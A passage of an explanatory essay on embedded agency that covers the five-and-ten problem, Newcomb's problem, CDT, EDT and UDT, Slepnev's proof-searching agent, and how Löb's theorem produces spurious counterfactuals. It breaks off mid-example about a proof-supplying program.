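# Embedded agency: do formal decision procedures make sense to an agent inside the world it models?

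## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the world it reasons about?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose among its options given what it believes and wants. Most models in the field place the agent outside the situation it is deciding about, which is harmless for many purposes. But an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. Its thinking is a process in that world, so its choice is a fact about the world that it could in principle work out as it does other facts.

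Since about 2010 a loose group of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have tried to write down decision procedures for agents that are part of the world they reason about. A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. Some of these procedures search for formal proofs about the agent's own actions, and it is far from obvious that an agent running such a search would recognise it as making a decision.

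### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life. No screen separates her from her environment, and her brain is one of the objects in it.

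The difference matters as soon as we try to define choosing well. The shortest formula is "pick the action a with the highest f(a)", where f is a function that gives each action a score. Suppose Alexei gets 3 points for pressing left and 7 for pressing right. Then f(left) = 3 and f(right) = 7, so he presses right. It is still true that f(left) = 3, even though he never collects those 3 points, because the score follows from the rules of the game, and the rules don't depend on which one he presses.

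Emmy has no such function. Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens, whereas Emmy "is the universe poking itself". She is part of her environment and takes only one action in it. If she goes right and gets 7, a complete description of her world includes that, but not what she would get by going left. To work that out, somebody has to decide which parts of the world to change and which to hold fixed when imagining that she goes left. Her brain would presumably have to be in a different state, but the description of what actually happens doesn't determine whether the brain of someone who thinks exactly as she does would be different too.

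Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find the same gap in more conventional notation. A dualistic agent is modeled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The model supplies a probability distribution P_a over outcomes for each action a. The agent multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total. For an embedded agent, some hidden state of the world may influence both the action and the outcome, and then the model does not determine P_a. The agent's action both affects the world and is evidence about it. Their example is looking at cat pictures, which may be a way of procrastinating and also a sign of bad air in the room.

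The best-known dualistic agent in theoretical work is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can implement AIXI exactly, so AIXI itself is outside the class of things it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI agent meets another, the true environment is not among those the first agent considers, so theorems that assume it is no longer apply to that agent.

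Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of embedded agents. Such agents

- do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The marks of embeddedness are connected. An environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and it is then unclear where the agent's output channel is, because the same decision comes out in several places. A small agent also cannot hold a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent and the model itself. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives one formal version of this picture, in which the environment is a computation that simulates the agent as it runs.

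### Three problems

In the five-and-ten problem, the first of the standard examples, an agent that can reason about its own program may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It cares only about money, so it should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant's version consists of two programs, an agent A() and a universe U(). The universe returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. Even in this simple setup, self-knowledge can lead an agent that seems sensible to take the $5.

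Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who thought of it. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

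In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way, and they know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place, and with these payoffs the two problems have the same payoff table.

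| The agent's choice | Predictor forecast one box, or twin cooperates | Predictor forecast two boxes, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, the bottom row pays $1,000 more. But a good predictor or a faithful twin makes two of the four cells very unlikely, and the better of the remaining two is in the top row. Demski and Garrabrant connect these puzzles to the five-and-ten problem through the image of a hole in the world. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to cut one piece shaped like itself out of the world so that the rest can be treated as a function of its action. In Newcomb's problem, several pieces have roughly that shape, including one in the predictor's head.

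### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the action that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. In Everitt and colleagues' formulation, both theories average over the hidden state s, which in Newcomb's problem is the content of the opaque box, and differ only in how they weight each state. EDT uses P(s | a), the state's probability given the action, and CDT uses P(s).

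An EDT agent facing the 99% predictor values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change whether the million is there. Whatever probability it gives to the box being full, taking both is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

A different case counts against EDT. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause the infection, but it is evidence of being infected, so the EDT agent avoids the kitten and is no healthier for it. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. A common defence of two-boxing is that the problem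 happens to reward irrational people.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post that takes embeddedness as its starting point. Dai imagines a decision program S with access to its own source code. The physical universe is a larger program that calls S. S receives an input X, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. S evaluates what would follow throughout the larger program if it returned Y on input X instead of Z. If a predictor is running something logically equivalent to S, the predictor's result changes along with S's. By contrast, the forum reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls the choice of a CDT agent "magic", because nothing inside the world model causes it.

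Under the later form of UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure in two steps. The agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. Then, when an input arrives, it returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input.

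A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows the effect. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands Alice very well, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, she would like to show it, because then p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card keeps p at ½ and costs her 25 cents. An agent following UDT hides even a low card. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT requires the earlier self to have already thought of every situation that could come up, which a small agent in a large world can't do.

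### Code, proof and "if"

Suppose the source code, or text, of a program B is "if 10 is greater than 5, return 10; otherwise return 5". Anyone who reads it can work out that B returns 10 without running it. B could do the same, since a standard technique called quining lets a program refer to its own source code.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. The usual setting is Peano arithmetic, a system of axioms about the natural numbers. It can express facts about programs because numbers can encode texts and computations. For example, "B returns 10" becomes a statement of arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic proves it. If an agent's program ends by returning some action, Peano arithmetic can prove that it returns that action and none of the others. Fallenstein's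 workshop note from December 2013, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, relies on this.

A sentence P is provable, written □P, if there is a proof of P in the system in use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, proofs have code numbers, so "some number codes a correct proof of P" is a statement of arithmetic, and the system can prove things about what it can prove. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, but Kurt Gödel constructed a true sentence, amounting to "I am not provable", that it cannot prove. This matters to decision theorists because, as Patrick LaVictoire writes in an introduction excerpted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an algorithm that considers its own output as part of the universe runs into the same basic kind of self-reference.

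The last concept needed is the meaning of "if". In arithmetic, "if A then B" is the material conditional, which means "not A, or B" and is false only when A is true and B is false. So "if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true, because 7 is odd. This reading works well for proofs but badly for counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were done that is not in fact done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* credits W. V. Quine with the observation that every counterfactual with a false "if" part is true when read as a material conditional. Even *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) applies the connective to indicative sentences, which record how things go together, and not to subjunctive ones about what would have been.

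Deliberation seems to need subjunctive conditionals. In Fallenstein's example, an agent in fact takes the $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, the material conditional "if it takes the $10, it gets $1" is true, and so are the versions in which it gets $10 or $1 million. The agent can't learn anything about the $10 bill from these conditionals.

### A working test

A decision procedure may return the right action every time and still make no sense to the agent running it. The agent's standpoint consists of what it knows before it decides, and what it can treat at that point as an open possibility or as a reason. Three questions serve as a working test of whether a procedure makes sense from that standpoint.

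One test of a decision procedure is whether it uses only what the agent can know before deciding. "Buy the winning ticket" describes the best action in a lottery, but it doesn't help anyone choose a ticket, because nobody knows beforehand which one will win. A table of payoffs for every action has a similar defect if only the person who posed the problem, from outside, can fill it in. The procedure can use probabilities instead of certainties, as long as the agent can work them out.

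A decision procedure can fail by choosing on grounds that don't show what is good or bad about an option. Yudkowsky and Soares use an invented rule, alphabetical decision theory, to make a point about rigged problems, but it also illustrates this failure. The rule picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Even if an agent knows the alphabet in advance and regards every option as available, the rule gives it no reason to want the action it picks. "If I take the $10, I get $1" looks much more like a reason, but when it is true only because the agent will not take the $10, it is no better a reason than alphabetical order.

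An agent can have more than one option from its own perspective even if it is deterministic, because a program with only one possible output may not have computed which output that is. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent like this. Its policy is deterministic, but its model of the world gives every action some positive probability, because otherwise the agent could not consider taking that action. Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis on what counts as an option, also takes the agent's perspective and holds that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

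A procedure can pass the test without being a good one. The CDT agent in Newcomb's problem passes because it appeals to something it knows (the money is already in place), gives a reason that bears on the options ($1,000 more either way) and regards both choices as open, but it usually doesn't get the million. Alexei passes easily because his knowledge of the game doesn't include his own next move. Passing is harder for Emmy because she can know her own source code before deciding, and if she reasons from it well enough, she may find that only one option is left.

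## How can an agent choose by searching for proofs?

A program can have its own source code and still compare several actions before returning one, even though the code already determines what it returns and so seems to leave nothing to choose. Slepnev (2010) described such a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, an August 2010 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work began. The program, which also has the source code of its entire world, is a proof-based agent, meaning that it picks its action by searching for formal proofs of what follows from each one.

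### Two programs

The construction consists of two programs that take no input. agent() returns a whole number that stands for an action. world() calls agent() and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic and agent() has the full text of both, so the problem involves no chance or missing information. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns as high a utility as possible, and the same agent() has to work in many different worlds that its author hasn't seen.

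The obvious method is to run world() and look. But world() calls agent(), which would run world() again, and so on without end. A later tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, describes the asymmetry: a world can simply run the agent it contains, while an agent can't run the world it is in and has to reason about it more abstractly, for instance by proof. Slepnev's agent goes through all formal proofs up to a fixed length and keeps every result of the form

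agent() = a implies world() = u

where a is an action and u is a number. When the search is over, the agent finds the result with the highest u and returns the a that goes with it. Only finitely many proofs fit under the length limit, so the search always ends. If it has turned up nothing of the right form, the agent can return zero or pick at random, as Slepnev suggested when a reader asked.

### Newcomb's problem, line by line

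Let 1 stand for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both boxes. Newcomb's problem then fits in a three-line program, which in slightly reworded form is:

```
world():
  1.  small = 1000
  2.  if agent() = 2 then big = 0, otherwise big = 1000000
  3.  if agent() = 2 then return big + small, otherwise return big
```

Line 2 is the predictor, who fills the opaque box by running the agent's own program. Line 3 is the agent's actual choice.

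Suppose agent() = 1. The condition in line 2 is false, so big is 1,000,000. The condition in line 3 is also false, so world() returns big. This proves that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000.

Now suppose that agent() = 2. Line 2 sets big to 0, and line 3 returns 0 + 1,000. This proves that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000.

Both proofs are short, and neither requires analyzing the code of agent(). They rely only on the fact that a deterministic program without input returns the same number each time it runs. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 therefore never occur, because they would require agent() to return one number in line 2 and another in line 3. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. Then world() runs, line 2 puts the million in the box, and line 3 returns it.

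Slepnev calls the reason this works "very weird." The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and the implication about taking both boxes is true only vacuously, as is any material conditional with a false "if" part. The implication about taking one box starts from the supposition that "agent() = 1", which the agent makes true by returning 1. Since that implication has a proof, world() must then return the million.

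The search finds exactly one number for each action, as long as the length limit leaves room for the few extra steps used in the argument below. A reader argued for this under the post, roughly as follows. If the search also found a proof that agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000, that result would win the comparison and the agent would take both boxes. It wouldn't get 5,000,000, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood, which it doesn't do. A proof that agent() = 2 implies world() = 3 wouldn't win the comparison by itself. But combined with the genuine result, it shows that agent() = 2 implies a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, including a utility of a trillion. The agent would act on the trillion, and Peano arithmetic would again have proved a falsehood.

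The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way if both prisoners run agent(). The search finds proofs that cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000, so the agent cooperates.

### How a program can contain itself

For any of this to be about the agent, the word "agent()" in the proofs has to refer to the very program that is running the search. A program can't do this by carrying a complete quotation of its own text, because the quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on. Quining gets around the problem with a template and an instruction for filling it in. It even works in English:

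Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line, although the line quotes only half of itself. A program can rebuild its own text in the same way, from a piece of data and some code that processes it. It can then print the text, count its letters, or search for proofs about it.

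*Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) proves the general theorem, which Stephen Kleene first proved in another form in the 1930s. For any task that takes a program's text and some further input, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. The program first constructs a copy of its text, rather than starting with one.

One of Fenner's examples is a program that searches for a proof that it will run forever, and stops if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would stop and the proof would be wrong. A system that proves only truths therefore contains no such proof, so the program does run forever. The system cannot prove this, just as it cannot prove its Gödel sentence. What a program does with proofs about itself therefore affects which proofs can exist.

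Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a slightly earlier post, describes a program that follows such proofs instead of acting against them. It searches for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise returns 0. Slepnev argued from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb that the program returns 1, though several readers expected 0 or an endless regress. In a harder version, two differently written programs each search for a proof that they return the same value, and cooperate if they find it. The instruction to cooperate is built into these programs, whereas the agent in the later post has to compare utilities.

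### Worlds that do not mention the agent

The agent is easy to find in the three-line program because it appears by name, as "agent()". One reader objected that nobody needs proofs for this, since we could replace every "agent()" in the text of world() with 1 and run it, do the same with 2, and keep the better action. Slepnev admitted that the proof search adds little in such cases, but it also lets the agent notice if world() calls some other program that provably returns the same value as agent().

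Vladimir Nesov built on this a few weeks later in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). In his version of Newcomb's problem, line 3 still calls agent(), but the predictor in line 2 runs a different program, agent2(), which returns the same number as agent() though its text may look nothing like the agent's. Replacing "agent()" with a number now goes wrong because it changes line 3 but not line 2. The content of the opaque box stays fixed, so taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more. A CDT agent reasons this way. An agent that searches for proofs can instead prove that agent2() = agent(). If agent() = 2, then agent2() = 2, the opaque box is empty, and world() = 1,000. The search arrives at the same two results as before, and the agent takes one box.

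In a third version, the world receives the agent's action as a labelled input. The problem is the same, but Nesov thinks the label is harmful because it makes it easy to treat the labelled route from action to outcome as the only one and forget the predictor. He advises plugging the input in, "forgetting about the seams", so that the world is again a program without inputs, and letting the agent work out how the outcome depends on its choice. He adds that line 3 could call yet another equivalent program. The agent's own text would then appear nowhere in the world, but the agent could still decide in the same way.

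Nesov calls this ambient control. The agent affects whatever it can prove something about by supposing that it acts one way or another, and it must find out what that includes. *Controlling Constant Programs* says, "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere," meaning that it has no fixed place from which it acts on the world.

Emmy's trouble was that she had no function f giving each of her actions a score. Nesov's *Notion of preference in ambient control* (2010) treats such a function as something for the agent to discover. The agent starts with definitions of its action and of the utility, neither of which refers to the other. It connects them by proving what utility follows from each action. If it can do this for every possible action, the results define f. Two such functions can't disagree, because the agent could then prove a contradiction from the assumption that it takes one of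 its possible actions. Most of the work of deciding is finding f, which ordinary decision theory includes in the statement of the problem.

An agent can use ambient control on a program like agent2() only if it finds a proof that the two are equivalent. Slepnev describes this as a very strong condition, though one that a world can meet. No general method can decide whether two programs return the same value, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time isn't equivalent to the agent. The world also has to respond only to the number the agent returns. If world() inspects the agent's source code or counts its computing steps, it can single out any program for punishment.

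*Identity and quining in UDT* argues that an agent should not recognise itself by its source code. In its "anti-Newcomb problem", the predictor ignores the actual player and simulates a UDT agent. A UDT player finds its own program in the predictor, treats this as the usual Newcomb's problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent took only one. The post proposes that an agent should identify itself partly by its origin, meaning the programmer or earlier program that produced it. Commenters replied that one can design a problem in which any given procedure loses. That is true, but the payoff here depends only on what the player does, so a penalty for its way of thinking doesn't fully explain why the UDT player gets less.

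### The debt to Wei Dai

Slepnev claims credit only for the formal details and traces the idea back through Nesov's ambient control and Dai's UDT to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post, which did not yet use the name "updateless", to August 13, 2009, one day less than a year before Slepnev's.

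Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* already contained the idea behind Nesov's agent2(), that a choice also determines what logically equivalent programs return. Dai included looser connections too, such as a subroutine that always returns the first bit of the decision program S's output. S uses a "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to these consequences, but Dai didn't specify how it works because nobody knew how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

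The proof search replaces that black box with a definite algorithm. LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* describes the approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematical proof, in place of Dai's mathematical intuition. The drawback is that the agent no longer has degrees of belief, only results it has or hasn't proved. One commenter on Slepnev's post tried to bring uncertainty back by letting the agent prove results that rest on an extra assumption X, and giving more weight to those with a shorter X. Slepnev answered that X could be "false", from which the agent could prove any utility.

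Unlike Dai's program, Slepnev's agent receives no observations, so for Slepnev's agent an action and a policy are the same thing. Nesov suggests that an agent with observations could return a small program specifying what to do in each case, which would be a policy in the UDT sense. Later versions of proof-based UDT replace the limit on proof length with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists, or reformulate the agent in modal logic.

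### What the agent cannot rule out

In Newcomb's problem the agent returns 1, so the statement "the agent returns 2" is just as false as "7 is even". The agent can still consider 2, assign it $1,000 and compare it with 1, because nothing it has proved rules out 2. Slepnev's title uses "could" in this sense, in which an action is possible for the agent as long as its reasoning has not ruled it out.

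If its proof system is sound, the agent generally can't prove which action it will take, even though it has its own code. Suppose that partway through the search it proved that agent() = 1. It could then prove that agent() = 2 is false, and so that "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000", since a false statement implies anything. The billion would beat every other outcome and the agent would return 2, so it would have proved something false about itself, which a sound system can't do. There may be an exception when the agent finds the proof so near the length limit that the extra step no longer fits.

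An onlooker can easily prove that agent() = 1 by running the program and writing down each step. The record amounts to a proof in Peano arithmetic, but it includes the agent's entire search, so it is too long for that search to reach. *Notion of preference in ambient control* therefore distinguishes what is provable from what the agent can prove before it has to act.

The agent can't prove that it will return 1, even after it has found 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two and has read in its own code that it returns the action with the highest number. It would also have to prove that it won't find a higher number, and it would find one if its proof system contained a contradiction. The agent can't rule that out because, as Gödel showed, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An onlooker who trusts arithmetic can assume it is consistent and conclude that the agent will return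 1.

One commenter on Slepnev's post wanted to give the agent an axiom that it maximises utility, meaning that if one action implies a higher number than another, the agent doesn't take the other. But the axiom covers every true implication, and when the agent takes one box, it is vacuously true that taking both implies a billion. The axiom then implies that the agent doesn't take one box, which is a contradiction. The actual program acts only on implications it has proved, and the rule for acting on them has to stay outside the theory in which it proves them.

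An agent that can't predict its own action can still know a good deal about itself. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* points out that such an agent may notice copies of itself elsewhere and infer that they will do whatever it does. In Newcomb's problem, this is all the agent needs to know about the predictor.

Slepnev says that the result explains only what an agent could do, not how the rest of the world could have been. One reader thought that ordinary physical counterfactuals were enough for both, such as the uncontroversial claim that doubling the temperature of a gas in a sealed container would double its pressure. Another reader had once hoped to treat choices the same way, by imagining that only one's future self's decision was different. But in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact physical copy, that change leaves the copy as it was, so the method recommends defecting.

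By the working test, Slepnev's agent uses only what it can establish before deciding, and it has more than one option open. It is less clear whether its proofs give it reasons. The proof about taking both boxes used the code of world(), and most people would accept that its conclusion describes what would have happened. But the argument that the method works covers only the action the agent takes. For example, a reader of the 2010 post imagined a search that finds a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. It follows that the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1.

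The same reader showed that an agent can choose badly if it relies on implications that are merely true. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent is confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It takes action 2, and both beliefs turn out to be true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Slepnev concluded that a source of such beliefs could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. Requiring proof excludes many of these empty truths. But a proof can also rely on the agent's own code instead of the world's, and may then be spurious, meaning it is valid only because the agent will not take the option.

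## How can valid proofs lead the agent to the worse option?

Unlike an agent that acts on a single proof, Slepnev's agent has some protection against spurious proofs, because it finishes its whole search before comparing results. As with the conflicting payoffs in Newcomb's problem, a spurious proof that the $10 bill brings in nothing would contradict the genuine one, and the agent would still take the bill.

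Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent of this kind for the five-and-ten problem. Slightly reworded, the two programs are:

```
U():
  if A() = 10 then return 10
  if A() = 5 then return 5

A():
  spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
    "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)",
    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds a proof with x > y then return 5
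  otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more. If its search for a proof is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it finds a valid proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. Such a proof exists because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, one that amounts to "I am provable." Nothing obvious settles whether it has a proof. If it has one it is true, and if it has none it is false, and neither case is contradictory. Löb showed that it does have a proof, and that the same holds for many other sentences. In Peano arithmetic and similar systems, if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. The system can also prove this fact about itself, which gives the usual formula:

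□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if it is provable that a proof of P would make P true, then P is provable.

In the university lecture slides *Gödel II*, Norrish calls Löb's theorem "the weirdest result of the course". The theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) only when it can already prove P. This is odd because we would expect a good system to prove □P → P for every P. We trust Peano arithmetic, so we would readily agree that if it proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even. But Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself unless it can also prove that 7 is even.

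The theorem rests on three conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter from Wolfgang Schwarz's logic course, explains why Peano arithmetic meets them:

1. If the system proves A, it also proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and the system can verify that it is one.
2. The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, we can put one after the other and add B as the last line.
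3. The system proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, but now the system has to prove it, and the details take about a dozen pages.

Schwarz introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Assume that S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we assumed that S is true, he exists. We have therefore shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. This is exactly what S states, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

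Arithmetic escapes this paradox because it has no way to express "is true" for its own sentences. It can express "is provable", though, and Löb's argument is what remains of the Santa Claus argument after that substitution. Suppose the system proves □P → P. By a technique closely related to quining, we can construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

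1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because S is equivalent to it.
2. By the third condition, "S is provable" is itself provable.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
4. We started from □P → P. So if S is provable, then P.
5. That is what S amounts to, so the system has now proved S.
6. By the first condition, it also proves that S is provable.
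7. From steps 4 and 6, it proves P.

The proof needs the starting assumption □P → P only at step 4, to get from "P is provable" to P. We have no such assumption for the claim that Santa Claus exists, so arithmetic doesn't prove it.

The same three conditions appear in many standard logics of knowledge and belief, where □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. A proof-based agent that uses Peano arithmetic doesn't become inconsistent, but Löb's theorem still affects what it does.

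### Why the agent takes the $5

Let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 implies U() = 5) and (A() = 10 implies U() = 0).

The first half is obviously true, and the second half looks obviously false. But suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.

1. The search then finds a proof with x > y, since P has x = 5 and y = 0.
2. The agent returns 5.
3. The universe returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
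4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "A() = 10" is false, and the second half of P is true as a material conditional.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true.

These steps use only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out. It therefore proves that if P is provable, then P is true, and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical mistake. P is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. The agent can also prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10, but the program does nothing with that proof because it has x < y. The forum reference page *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes such results as low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

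Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help. An agent with very little time finds no proof with x > y and takes the $10, whereas one with plenty of time finds such a proof and takes the $5. The agent that takes the $5 also never learns what the $10 would have earned, because it never takes the $10.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I will take it". This follows because any proof that the agent takes the $5 can be extended to a proof of P, and any proof of P that the agent finds makes it take the $5. The rule is faulty because it treats a proof that the agent will do something as a reason to do it. The post compares the agent to a person who plans to drink coffee, but who will do something disastrous instead if they can prove that they will do it. By Löb's theorem, they do the disastrous thing.

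A self-fulfilling proof can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. The theorem leads to whichever action a program ties to finding a proof, which in FairBot is the good one.

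Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but the agent has to stop searching at some point. One reader of a forum post on the problem objected that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to such an agent. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) addressed this gap with a version for limited resources. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a version for a specific proof system and checked their framework in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

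Their version concerns a sentence that mentions the length limit k. Suppose the system proves that, for every large enough k, the sentence is true if it has a proof no longer than k. Then, for every k above some threshold, such a proof exists. The five steps above work for an agent with any limit k, so every such agent with a high enough limit takes the $5. The theorem guarantees that there is a threshold but doesn't give its value, so we can't use it to determine whether a limit of, for example, a million characters is high enough.

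### Why the same argument doesn't work for the $10

If proofs can be self-fulfilling, the agent might just as well talk itself into the $10. Let M be the mirror image of P:

(A() = 5 implies U() = 0) and (A() = 10 implies U() = 10).

If the agent takes the $10, M is true, but M's first half is true only vacuously. Eigil Rischel raised this in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of this part of the survey. If Löb's theorem applied to both P and M, the agent would have to take both bills, and Rischel suspected the setup was inconsistent.

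The argument for M fails at its first step. The agent returns 5 when it finds a proof of P, but it has no rule for returning 10 when it finds a proof of M. It returns 10 only if it finds no proof with x > y. So even if M is provable, we still have to show that the search finds no such proof before we can conclude that the agent takes the $10.

We assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that M is provable. M and P give different payoffs for each action, so if P were also provable, it would follow that the agent returns neither 5 nor 10, which is impossible. Every other sentence with x > y conflicts with M in the same way. The search therefore finds no proof of any sentence with x > y, so the agent returns 10 and M is true.

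But the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, as Löb's theorem shows. Peano arithmetic is consistent if it doesn't prove that 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, its consistency is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If arithmetic proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the step that the argument for M needs.

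After an exchange with another commenter, Rischel wrote that the agent needs a proof to choose the $5 and can choose the $10 only if it doesn't find one. It can't prove in advance that it won't find one.

So the asymmetry comes from the program, not the money. In reply to another reader, Demski noted that if the program first checked for a proof that the $10 is better, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10. A more even-handed program could act on whichever kind of proof it found first, but then the order of the search would decide which option it takes. Demski added that people who build theorem provers usually think of proofs as a fixed set to search through. They don't expect the order of the search to affect which theorems are true, but here it does.

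### A proof searcher that feeds the agent bad proofs

The agent above accepts a proof that one bill beats the other and looks no further. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a more demanding agent. The post credits Fallenstein with first seeing the problem and supplies the formal version that two other forum members had requested.

Slepnev's agent receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action leads to a certain payoff and that every other action leads to at most that payoff, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides what to do on its own. The payoff is 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

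The program that supplies the proof looks for a proof of one particular sentence, X, and returns it if it finds it:

Action 1 leads to a payoff of 5, and any other action leads to a payoff of at most 5.
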